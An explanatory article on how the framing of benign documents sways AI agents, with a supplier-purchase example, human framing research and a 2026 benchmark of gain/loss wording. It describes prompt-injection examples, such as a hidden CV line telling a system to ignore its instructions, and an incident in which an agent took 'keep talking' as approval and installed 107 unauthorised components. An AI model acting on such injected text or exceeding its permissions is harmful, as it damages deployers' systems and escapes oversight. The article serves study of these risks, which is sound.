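# How the framing of ordinary documents affects the decisions of AI agents

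## How a document reaches an agent's decision

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools to do things like search the web, open files, fill in forms, send messages and place orders. Before acting, it usually reads a lot of text, such as web pages, reports, emails, reviews and product listings, much of which people wrote for other people. Writers choose their words, set a tone, take sides and decide how to lay out options. In humans, such choices can change a decision even when the facts stay the same, which psychologists call a *framing effect*. It is an open question how far ordinary documents affect agents in this way when they contain no hidden instructions or falsified information.

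Cuadros and Maiga (2026) note in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* that most research on agent safety starts from an attacker who wants to manipulate the system. Such research is of limited help to a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an agent for its own tasks and documents, because many of those documents come from people who did not have the agent in mind.

### The agent loop

Suppose a manufacturer asks an AI agent to buy 200 replacement pumps, and two suppliers, Alder and Birch, can both deliver them. The agent can read a trade body's report on reliability, a product page from each supplier and a set of customer reviews, and it has an order form to fill in. Its only instruction is to choose the better supplier and place the order.

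A programmer could write this job as a fixed sequence of steps and use the model only to fill in each one. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls that a workflow and keeps the word "agent" for systems in which the model itself decides what to do next and which tool to use. In an agent, a document's framing can therefore affect which page the model opens next and when it stops looking, as well as its final answer.

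*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs, and a purchasing agent would run in much the same way. The software around the model, called the *harness*, builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message, and one turn can include hundreds of tool calls. The model's *context* is all the text it has available when it produces its next output.

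For the pumps, the agent might begin by searching for both suppliers. The report, the product pages and the reviews are added to the context as tool results. The model writes notes, such as that Birch is more punctual and Alder is cheaper, and chooses a plan. It then opens the order form, checks which supplier the form has selected, and submits it. Finally, it sends a message to the purchasing manager.

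In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, followed by the latest results. If the agent opens a report at its third step, the report's exact wording is therefore still in the context at its thirtieth.

Documents enter the context in several ways. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the system fetches passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context before the model answers. It often finds them by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a shift towards letting agents run their own searches and fetch material "just in time". Some systems combine the two methods. Other text arrives without a search. *Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) mentions email, calendars and Slack messages alongside web pages and tool outputs. However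 the text arrives, a person or program has usually chosen it. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) describes an agent as acting on "a context assembled for it". Search rankers, retrieval systems, recommenders and memory systems assemble that context.

Long jobs can approach the maximum length of a context. Near the limit, many harnesses *compact* the conversation, replacing the history with a shorter summary. Agents can also keep notes in a file and reload them later, or pass the reading to sub-agents. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may go through tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. So the model that picks the pump supplier may have seen only another model's summary of the reliability report. In that case, any slant in the report can affect the decision only if the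 summary preserves it.

### One stream of text

A model receives its instructions and its documents as one continuous sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains how developers try to structure that sequence by labelling each stretch of text with a role, such as system, user or tool. The roles carry different amounts of authority. The deployer's standing instructions outrank the user's messages, while web pages and other tool outputs rank lower still and "should inform but not command".

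The labels are part of the text too, and the model has to learn to respect them. David C contrasts language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A programmer can write a database query so that the software never runs a customer's input as a command. Language models offer no such guarantee, because they only predict the next token from the tokens so far. Developers rely on training instead. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), a study of text written to steer agents, describes "instruction-hierarchy" training, which teaches models to rank what a tool returns below what the user provides directly.

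Even if training taught a model to treat tool outputs strictly as information and never as instructions, framing could still affect its decisions. A glowing adjective on a product page or an alarming phrase in a report is not an instruction, so a model could ignore every instruction it found in a document and still favour the supplier with the more flattering description.

### Benign framing and its neighbours

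*Benign framing* is the wording, tone, stance (the side taken on a disputed question) or presentation of a document that contains no instructions to the model and no false statements. It is easy to confuse with some better-known problems.

*Prompt injection* is text that someone places in a document as an instruction meant to take over the model. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the application. A confident, well-organised CV without such a line is not prompt injection. In the pump example, the equivalent would be invisible text on Birch's product page telling any AI system to order from Birch.

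*Poisoning* puts false or adversarial records where a retrieval system will find them, for instance a fabricated failure rate for Alder's pumps. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* reports a warning from one of the researchers that a handful of poisoned documents in a RAG collection can reliably skew an agent's output on particular queries. Usman points out that even without poisoning or injection, a ranker can produce a one-sided context from ordinary, relevant items. A security filter then has no malicious string to remove.

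*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) uses *sycophancy* to mean a model's habit of going along with whatever opinion the user has expressed, which it learns when developers train it on people's ratings. If the purchasing manager adds "I've always liked Alder" to the request and the agent picks Alder to match the manager's opinion, that is sycophancy. The same sentence in a customer review is part of a document, so its influence counts as framing.

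Cuadros and Maiga sort these problems by whether anyone meant to manipulate the agent and whether the trigger came from the person giving the task or from the agent's surroundings. Indirect prompt injection is deliberate and comes from the surroundings. Sycophancy involves no attacker and comes from the exchange with the user. They found no established name for material that comes from the surroundings with no attacker behind it, so they provisionally propose "ambient persuasion". Their term covers unauthorised actions that follow such content. Benign framing is broader because it also includes cases where the agent does only what it was authorised to do but makes a different choice than it otherwise would.

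Marketing copy is a borderline case. Unlike a weather report, it is meant to change a decision, but its writers aim to persuade people, and agents read it only incidentally. Halimeh and colleagues observe that agents now shop on sites designed partly to steer human customers. Other text is written specifically to influence agents. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* tests snippets that tie an invented concept to harm, and the Google DeepMind researchers count emotional or authoritative-sounding content as a trap when someone plants it to disrupt an agent's reasoning. The words could be identical in both cases. Even "order today", though worded as an instruction, is ordinary copy when a shop addresses it to its customers.

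A workable rule is to treat marketing copy as benign framing when it addresses human buyers and its factual claims are true. Deployers cannot always tell who the intended reader was, and the rule will probably get harder to apply as sellers learn how much of their traffic comes from agents.

### Five changes to the same purchase

Testing the effect of framing requires changing how the facts are presented without changing the facts. In the pump purchase, Alder charges €410 a pump and delivered 92% of its orders on time last year, while Birch charges €445 and delivered 96% on time. The warranties are the same. Alder would save the company €7,000 on the full order, and Birch would lower the risk of a stalled production line, so a sensible buyer could choose either. A close choice like this makes a good test because presentation would probably make little difference if Birch were both cheaper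 and more punctual.

Each row of the table changes one document and leaves the others as they were.

| What varies | One version | Other version | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss wording, in the reliability report | 96% of Birch's deliveries and 92% of Alder's arrived on time | 4% of Birch's deliveries and 8% of Alder's arrived late | The delivery records |
| Praise, on Birch's product page | The specification, with some neutral filler | The same specification, with "a superb pump from a wonderful team" | Price, specification, warranty, length of the page |
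| Selection of reviews | Five that favour Alder, five that favour Birch | Two that favour Alder, eight that favour Birch | The text and accuracy of each review, the number of reviews |
| Emotional tone, in the report's opening note | A dry paragraph about the trade body's new office | A grieving tribute to a colleague, equally long | Every sentence about pumps or suppliers |
| Preselected option, on the order form | Alder already ticked | Birch already ticked | Both options, their prices, the freedom to switch |

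The two versions of the reliability report are an example of *equivalence framing*, where each description logically implies the other. They are equivalent only if the trade body counts every delivery as either on time or late. If it drops cancelled orders from one of the counts, the versions report different facts, and comparing them no longer tests the wording alone. The wording might matter because the on-time figures, 96 and 92, look close together, while the late figure doubles from 4 to 8.

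The praise on Birch's page is *evaluative language*, meaning praise or criticism that adds no checkable fact. "Used in 300 factories" would not count, because an agent could check it and might reasonably give it weight. The neutral filler controls for length, since a longer page could attract more attention regardless of its content.

The reviews are an unusual case because, although each one is genuine, ten reviews that split eight to two give the agent different information from ten that split evenly. A set of individually accurate documents that mostly favours one side is called *one-sided selection*. Usman stresses that an agent is supposed to update on relevant evidence, and calling a response to any of these frames an error needs a separate argument. The tribute in the report's opening note is at the other extreme, since it has no bearing on pumps.

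On the order form, the ticked supplier is the *default*, the option that takes effect unless the chooser changes it. Here the two versions differ slightly in effort, because switching away from the default takes one more action. An agent that leaves the tick alone might have weighed it as a recommendation, or might have skipped the field.

### When the output is a purchase

A person who asks a chatbot about pumps can question its answer, look at the report or ignore the advice. Halimeh and colleagues write that an agent commits to a choice by acting on it. The manager may first learn of the decision from the order confirmation.

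Agents sometimes act without a person checking each action first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, early that year, new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The experienced users were still watching, and interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, but an interruption comes only after the agent has started on something. In a wider sample of nearly a million tool calls by many companies' agents, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% looked irreversible.

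Those averages are fairly reassuring, but they are limited evidence about purchasing. Claude itself classified the calls, and almost half of them were for software engineering, where changes to code are often easy to undo. A confirmed order for 200 pumps is more like the report's example of an irreversible act, an email to a customer.

An incident at a university laboratory prompted Cuadros and Maiga's paper. The lead researcher forwarded a social media thread about a software tool to an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for discussion. The thread was written for human developers and did not ask anyone to install anything. When the researcher asked for the day's insights, the agent presented the tool as the answer to a problem in the lab's set-up. The researcher replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent took this for approval, installed 107 unauthorised components, overwrote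 a registry and attempted an administrator command. This took twelve minutes, and only a review days later revealed the full damage.

The case is poor evidence that the thread's framing caused the agent's actions. The agent had unrestricted access to the machine and conflicting instructions. Six hours earlier, before a second agent told it to stand down, it had also recommended installing the same tool. We can't tell whether a duller thread would have led to a different outcome. But the agent acted well before anyone had examined the reasoning behind its actions.

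Repetition adds to the problem. *Building effective agents* warns that errors can compound within a single run, as each step uses the results of the one before. Bias can also accumulate across runs. Random variation in an agent's choices between Alder and Birch would roughly cancel out over a year, but a slanted document that every run retrieves pushes the choices in the same direction each time. At 1,000 orders a year, a report whose wording moved 5% of decisions towards Birch would send Birch 50 extra orders. Twenty human buyers, each with their own habits and sources, would be less likely to all lean the same way.

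Reading the agent's final messages may not reveal it either. Jeong and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that consults fewer sources for a medical summary because of earlier, unrelated persuasion. The summary is still fluent and plausible, and nothing in it shows that the agent consulted fewer sources. Each of the 50 extra pump orders would look just as ordinary, since Birch is a good supplier and the agent can always cite Birch's delivery record.

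## Framing and defaults in human decisions, and when a frame is evidence

Whether the 50 extra orders for Birch are mistakes depends on whether the report's wording gave the agent useful information. Psychologists have debated the same question about people for more than forty years. Their experiments show that wording and preselected options can change people's choices, though the average effect is probably smaller than the best-known estimates. Some of these changes are reasonable, because a writer's choice of words can reveal what the writer knows.

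### The disease problem

The most famous framing experiment is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 students read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose Program A, the certain option.

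Another 155 students read the same story with the results given as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Program C has the same outcome as A, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and D has the same outcomes and odds as B. Yet only 22% of these students chose C, the certain option, 50 percentage points below the share of the first group who chose A. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

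The two versions differ in tone and in what they leave out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, whereas the risky option states both possible results. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, a later study of 81 variants in samples of 906 and 521 people, attributes part of the effect to such mismatches. The usual pattern can grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether the descriptions give the good part of an outcome, the bad part or both. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of wording therefore has to control what each version leaves out.

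### Why the preference reverses

Expected utility, the standard theory of choice, values an option by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Programs A and C lead to the same outcome, so anyone who follows the theory has to rate them equally. In Tversky and Kahneman's alternative, *prospect theory*, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, which wording can change. The word "saved" can lead readers to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while "die" can lead them to start from no deaths and count each victim as a loss.

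The theory then gives each gain or loss a subjective value. The difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120, so value rises less steeply as gains grow, and losses flatten out in the same way. Losses also hurt more than equal gains please. In a common version of the formula, with numbers that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. Applied to the disease problem, with the stated probabilities, it gives these scores:

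| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A: 200 people saved for certain | 200^0.88 | 105.9 |
| B: one-third chance of saving 600 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 | 92.8 |
| C: 400 people die for certain | −2.25 × 400^0.88 | −438.5 |
| D: two-thirds chance that 600 die | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) | −417.7 |

A scores higher than B, and D scores higher than C because its score is less negative. So the same person, using the same formula, chooses the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other.

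The reversal comes from the exponent, not from the loss factor of 2.25, which multiplies C and D equally. Saving 200 people has 38% of the value of saving all 600, though they are only a third of the group, so it looks better than a one-third chance of saving everyone. Similarly, 400 deaths are two-thirds of 600 but carry 70% of the negative value, so they look worse than a two-thirds chance of losing everyone. With an exponent of 1, the options in each pair would tie.

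The full theory also replaces probabilities with "decision weights". Tversky and Kahneman argue that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which makes a sure gain even more attractive and a sure loss even more unpleasant. The formula still predicts only what a typical person prefers, so it can't explain why 28% of the first group took the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman themselves called the theory approximate and incomplete.

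### Other kinds of framing

The disease problem is an example of *risky choice framing*, in which people choose between options that differ in risk, usually a sure thing and a gamble. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguishes this from two other types. *Attribute framing* describes one property of a thing in positive or negative terms. People rate ground beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat", and they are more willing to accept a medical treatment when they are told its survival rate is 80% than when they are told its mortality rate is 20%. *Goal framing* presents the same consequence either as a benefit of doing something or as a loss from not doing it. A supplier might tell buyers that they will keep a discount if they order by Friday, or that they will lose it if they don't.

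The reliability report in the pump purchase uses attribute framing. Neither "96% on time" nor "4% late" offers a gamble, so the calculation for the disease problem doesn't apply here. The traditional explanation is simpler. As Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it, "lean" brings more positive associations to mind than "fat", and those associations influence the judgment.

Writers can also divide up a risk in different ways. Tversky and Kahneman mention an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when it was described as effective in half of cases than when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally likely strains. A seller could similarly make a pump warranty that covers half of all faults more appealing by describing it as complete cover against one type of fault.

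In most of these experiments, each person saw only one version, so the results show differences between groups but not which individuals would have decided differently with the other version. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) avoided this problem by giving 102 people both versions a week apart. This comparison is easier with agents, because a tester can show an agent the second version in a fresh run, with no memory of the first.

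### Why people keep the default

An employer sets a default for retirement savings by either waiting for staff to sign up or enrolling them automatically and letting them opt out. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2001 field study by Madrian and Shea, which found that employees were 50% more likely to take part when enrolment was automatic. It also cites the well-known comparison of organ donor registration rates, which are in the high nineties in countries that register everyone who doesn't object and far lower in countries where people have to opt in. But countries differ in many other ways, so the savings study is better evidence of the default's own effect.

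One reason people stay with a default is that switching takes effort, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. Another reason is *implied endorsement*: people may assume that whoever set the default thinks it is the best choice for them.

The default can also serve as a reference point, in which case the loss factor in prospect theory applies. Suppose the manufacturer's order form has Alder ticked and a human buyer treats Alder as the starting point. Switching to Birch then means losing €35 a pump and gaining some punctuality. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, with the same exponent as before, the buyer will switch only if the extra punctuality is worth more than about €88 a pump. If Birch is ticked instead, switching means giving up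 that punctuality to save €35, and the buyer will switch only if it is worth less than about €14. A buyer who values the punctuality between those two amounts will keep whichever supplier the form has ticked.

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, from studies that compared opt-in with opt-out defaults. The average effect was d = 0.68, meaning the two groups' averages were 0.68 standard deviations apart. In the studies with a yes-or-no outcome, the effect was about 27 percentage points. The results varied a great deal. Of the 58, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative.

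To find out why, two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design would trigger effort, endorsement and the sense of an existing status quo. Defaults had larger effects where the raters saw more endorsement or a stronger status quo. The effort ratings were not significantly related to the size of the effect, but this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. The raters were also inferring participants' thinking from descriptions of the experiments.

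### How large the effects are

Defaults are one kind of *nudge*, a change to how a choice is presented that leaves every option open and barely affects the incentives. Other nudges include reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with what other people do. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled the research on all of them. It covered 447 effect sizes from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

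That average will be too high if researchers write up their successes but not their failures. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of this bias, and the estimate fell from 0.43 to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

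Maier and colleagues found that, overall, the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one, though the title of their letter is easy to misread as saying that nudges don't work. For nudges that change the information people receive, they found strong evidence that the average effect was zero. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, which include defaults, the corrected estimate was 0.12 and the evidence was inconclusive. Effects also varied widely between studies in nearly every category, so some nudges may work well even where the average is close to zero.

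Government trials provide a check that doesn't depend on a statistical correction. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the records, including the failures, of two large American "nudge units", teams that test such methods on public services. Across 126 randomised trials with 23 million people, nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by the small size of the academic trials, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

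Statistically significant results from small trials tend to overstate the effect. In the 2020 working paper by DellaVigna and Linos, the typical group receiving a nudge in the academic sample had 484 people, and the typical trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 percentage points or more. If the true effect is one or two points, a trial of that size will usually produce a significant result only when chance has inflated the estimate. In the government sample, the typical group had about 10,000 people, and the typical trial could detect effects of 0.8 points.

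Defaults may be an exception to this shrinkage. DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their main analysis, and the nudge units had rarely been free to try them, so the 1.4-point average mostly reflects letters, emails and reminders. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults among the few nudges they would still expect to have large and consistent effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked the default studies for publication bias and found signs that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they warn that their tests are unreliable when results vary so widely.

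For framing in the narrower sense, Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger that found an effect of d = 0.31 on risky choices, less than half their own figure for defaults. Not every rewording can be expected to move choices by 50 points, as the disease problem did.

People's existing preferences may explain some of the variation. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, describes research in which people's response to a nudge depended on whether they already wanted the option it favoured, but not on whether they were told about the nudge.

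### What a choice of words can reveal

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that many people who respond to a frame are drawing a sensible conclusion from it, rather than showing the weakness described so far.

A writer's choice of frame can give readers information even when the alternatives are logically equivalent. "80% survive" and "20% die" imply each other, which is the basis for calling framing effects irrational, but the writer may have had a reason for choosing one over the other. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore propose a stricter test than logical equivalence. Two frames are *information equivalent* only if readers can infer nothing relevant to their decision from which frame the writer chose.

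Sher and McKenzie's later chapter, *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describes a test of whether speakers' wording does reveal information in this way. People rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some dice had five white sides and one black, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice so that the outcomes would not just follow the colours. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of people with a mostly white die described the result by how often black came up, compared with 36% of people with a mostly black die. Speakers tended to mention the colour that came up more often than they would have expected.

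Listeners pick up on the pattern too. In another experiment, researchers asked people with one full glass and one empty glass to pour water from one to the other and then hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". They were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty cup. Questionnaires showed that they hadn't realised what the researchers were testing.

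In another experiment, closer to a product review, participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless, with the same success rate either way, and then described the team to a supervisor. They were much more likely to give the success rate, rather than the equivalent failure rate, when the team was brilliant. A supervisor would therefore have been right to think at least a little better of a team described by its success rate.

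Beef labelled "25% fat" may likewise be fattier than most, and a treatment described by its mortality rate may be deadlier than usual. Holmes and colleagues present this explanation as a rival to the one based on positive associations, but both could be true of the same reader. Even when a reader's judgement shifts in a sensible direction, the shift may be too large or too small, and the reader may not have reached it by reasoning about the writer.

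The argument is weaker for the disease problem, where Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether information leakage plays an important part. In one of their unpublished experiments, people chose between the two programmes with every outcome spelled out, then described them to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so the descriptions did leak the writers' preferences. But nearly everyone described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, whichever option they preferred. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the original wording, which describes both options the same way.

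The same reasoning applies to defaults. In four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006, *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*) found that defaults work partly because people take them as a sign of what the policymaker recommends. This fits a 2017 study by Tannenbaum and colleagues, as reported by Jachimowicz and colleagues, in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them, a difference that inertia alone shouldn't produce.

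### How much a frame is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a choice of words should count. Suppose an independent reviewer tests a pump 100 times and it works 90 times. The reviewer can write that it "succeeded in 90% of tests" or "failed in 10%". The reviewer also knows things the score leaves out, such as how the pump handled dirty water. Suppose that, among pumps with this score, the reviewer uses the "succeeded" wording for 80% of the good ones and 40% of the poor ones.

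A buyer who starts out thinking the pump is equally likely to be good or poor should reason like this on reading "succeeded":

P(good | "succeeded") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3

The reviewer uses the "failed" wording for the remaining 20% of good pumps and 60% of poor ones, so a buyer who reads "failed" should lower the probability that the pump is good to 0.1 / 0.4, or 1/4. The test score is the same in both reviews, but a rational buyer is 42 percentage points more confident in the pump after reading the favorable review than after reading the "failed" one.

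How much the wording should change a reader's estimate depends on how differently the writer describes good and poor products. On a product page, a manufacturer will emphasize success almost regardless of the product's quality. If manufacturers use the "succeeded" wording for 98% of good pumps and 96% of poor ones, reading it should raise the probability that a pump is good from 50% to only about 50.5%. If a template produces the same sentence for every pump, the wording should not change that probability at all.

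The wording also stops being useful evidence once the reader knows what prompted it. If the reviewer adds that the pump clogged in dirty water, the buyer shouldn't mark it down again for the word "failed". In the original purchase, the trade body reports either on-time deliveries for both suppliers or late deliveries for both. Choosing "late" might suggest that lateness is common in the trade, but that would apply equally to Birch and Alder, and the agent already has both suppliers' figures.

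### When a shift counts as an error

These cases suggest a rule for judging agents. When an agent's decision changes with the framing of a document, the change is an error if at least one of the following is true:

- The agent has good reason to know that the frame carries no information about the options.
- The change is larger than the information in the frame justifies.
- The change goes against an aim that the user has stated.

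The tribute at the top of the reliability report clearly carries no information. Wording is harder to judge, even in a controlled experiment. Suppose a tester tosses a coin to choose between "succeeded" and "failed". The choice of word is then uninformative, but the agent hasn't been told that. If it responds as it would to an ordinary reviewer's wording, it may be relying on a sound assumption about how people write. The experiment shows that the agent is sensitive to the wording. To show that this sensitivity is irrational, the tester would need to tell the agent about the coin toss and find that it still responds to the wording. A deployer may want to reduce the sensitivity even if it is rational, if the agent's real documents come from sellers or templates.

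Expressing a change in money helps us judge whether it is too large. Suppose a good pump is worth €60 more to the factory than a poor one. In the reviewer example, the "succeeded" wording raises the probability of a good pump from 1/2 to 2/3. That increase of 1/6 justifies paying up to €10 more, which is one-sixth of €60. An agent that pays €35 more because of the wording has overreacted.

Counting choices alone can hide how much weight an agent gives the wording. If two pumps are otherwise equal, even slight evidence is a good reason to pick the same one every time, so an agent that switches completely when the wording changes may not be overreacting. A tester can vary the price gap to see how much extra the agent will pay for the pump the wording favors.

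Sometimes we can call a choice a mistake without estimating how much information the frame carries, because the choice defeats the chooser's own purpose. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better either way. When the researchers showed another 86 people the combined results, all of them picked the better pair. The popular answer is a mistake for anyone who wants more money, whatever they think the experimenters meant by the wording.

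An agent's user can set the same kind of standard. If the purchasing manager asks for the cheapest supplier with at least 90% of deliveries on time, both suppliers qualify, and Alder is the right choice because it is cheaper. If the report leads the agent to choose Birch instead, it has caused an error, even if its wording contained a genuine hint that Birch makes the better pump. The instruction in the original example, to choose "the better supplier", doesn't specify how to weigh price against punctuality, so a change in the decision may be undesirable without being clearly wrong.

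Under this rule, an agent's choices should sometimes change with the framing. An agent that never responded to framing would ignore the reviewer's choice of "failed" and any knowledge of the pump behind it. It would also ignore useful defaults. If the manufacturer's own purchasing system ticks Alder because the company has negotiated a contract with Alder, the agent has a good reason to leave the tick alone. If a marketplace ticks whichever supplier pays it the highest commission, the tick is evidence about the commission but hardly any evidence about the pumps. If the software ticks Alder because it comes first in the alphabet, an agent that knows this and still chooses Alder because of the tick has made a mistake.

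## The same facts worded as a gain or a loss

An investment with a 60% chance of success has a 40% chance of failure. If a model's advice depends on which figure it reads, the odds can't explain the difference. Several research groups tested language models on pairs like this in 2026, and most found that the wording changed the answers. But nearly all of them put the wording in the prompt, while an agent will often read it in a document.

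### Advice on 240 risky decisions

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, built a benchmark called FrameBench-HPS from 240 high-stakes decisions about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, a person with $20,000 in savings is thinking of putting $8,000 into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome. The loss version gives a 40% chance that the investment won't lead to one. A neutral version gives the "estimated probability of a positive outcome" as 60%. Each decision appears in all three versions at success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, which makes 2,880 prompts. Two people checked that each gain and loss pair described the same problem and that neither version contained an extra hint.

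Seven models answered each prompt in a separate conversation. They recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5. A *category change* means that a model's recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions. A *direct reversal* is a category change in which one answer was "yes" and the other "no". Of 6,644 complete sets of answers, 2,153 (32.4%) contained a category change, but only 42 (0.63%) contained a direct reversal.

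| Model | Category change | Direct reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |

GPT-4o-mini pulls the average up, but the other six still average about 27%.

Almost all of the changes (98.1%) were moves into or out of "uncertain", and most of them were toward "no". In 1,301 cases a model went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Only 129 moves involving "uncertain" went toward "yes". Loss wording therefore made the models less favourable to the proposed action, whereas in the disease problem it made people more willing to gamble. The two results are compatible because the loss wording here describes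 only the proposed action and not the alternative, which makes the test more like labelling beef "25% fat".

The models also rated the same action as riskier when the facts were worded as a loss, by 0.29 points on average. The gap was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and 0.11 when it was 80%. Three human raters, who didn't know which wording a model had seen, thought the answers to the loss versions made the action sound riskier.

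Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so Zhang and colleagues measured this *same-input variation* separately. They rewrote 32 of the decisions in a conversational style and ran each version three times on three of the models. Two runs of the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for a gain run and a loss run. Same-input variation could therefore account for only about a fifth of the disagreement between gain and loss runs.

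It is less clear whether the models were wrong to respond to the framing. A user who mentions the 40% chance of failure may already be having doubts, and by Sher and McKenzie's argument a good adviser would notice. Most of the scenarios also have no correct answer, because they leave out how much the person would gain and how much loss they could bear. The benchmark measures how consistent the advice is, and a model could consistently give bad advice.

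### What an agent does with "uncertain"

Someone who only wants advice might find a direct reversal rate of 0.63% reassuring, because an answer of "uncertain" leaves the decision with them, but an agent has to do something with that answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) studies Jev, a model that returns choices, scores and probabilities instead of open-ended text. The paper notes that framing can affect later decisions when software uses such judgments directly.

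Suppose the pump manufacturer's harness places an order when the model outputs "yes", refers the decision to the purchasing manager when it outputs "uncertain", and drops the supplier when it outputs "no". A move from "yes" to "uncertain" delays the order and takes up some of the manager's time. A move from "uncertain" to "no", the most common change in FrameBench-HPS, is harder to catch because the manager never hears about the supplier.

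If there is no manager to ask, the harness has to treat "uncertain" as either a go-ahead or a refusal. In the benchmark, a harness that went ahead only on "yes" would have acted differently under the two wordings in 11% to 13% of cases, depending on how the 129 unusual moves divide. A harness that went ahead unless the answer was "no" would have acted differently in 20% to 22%. A deployer who counted only direct reversals between "yes" and "no" would miss nearly all of these differences.

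### Stating both halves of the probability

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues rewrite each probability in a standard form before giving it to the model, a method they call *probability canonicalization*. "A 60% chance that it will work" and "a 40% chance that it won't" both become a sentence that gives a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome. On the 32 conversational decisions, this reduced the rate of category changes from 34.2% to 6.7%.

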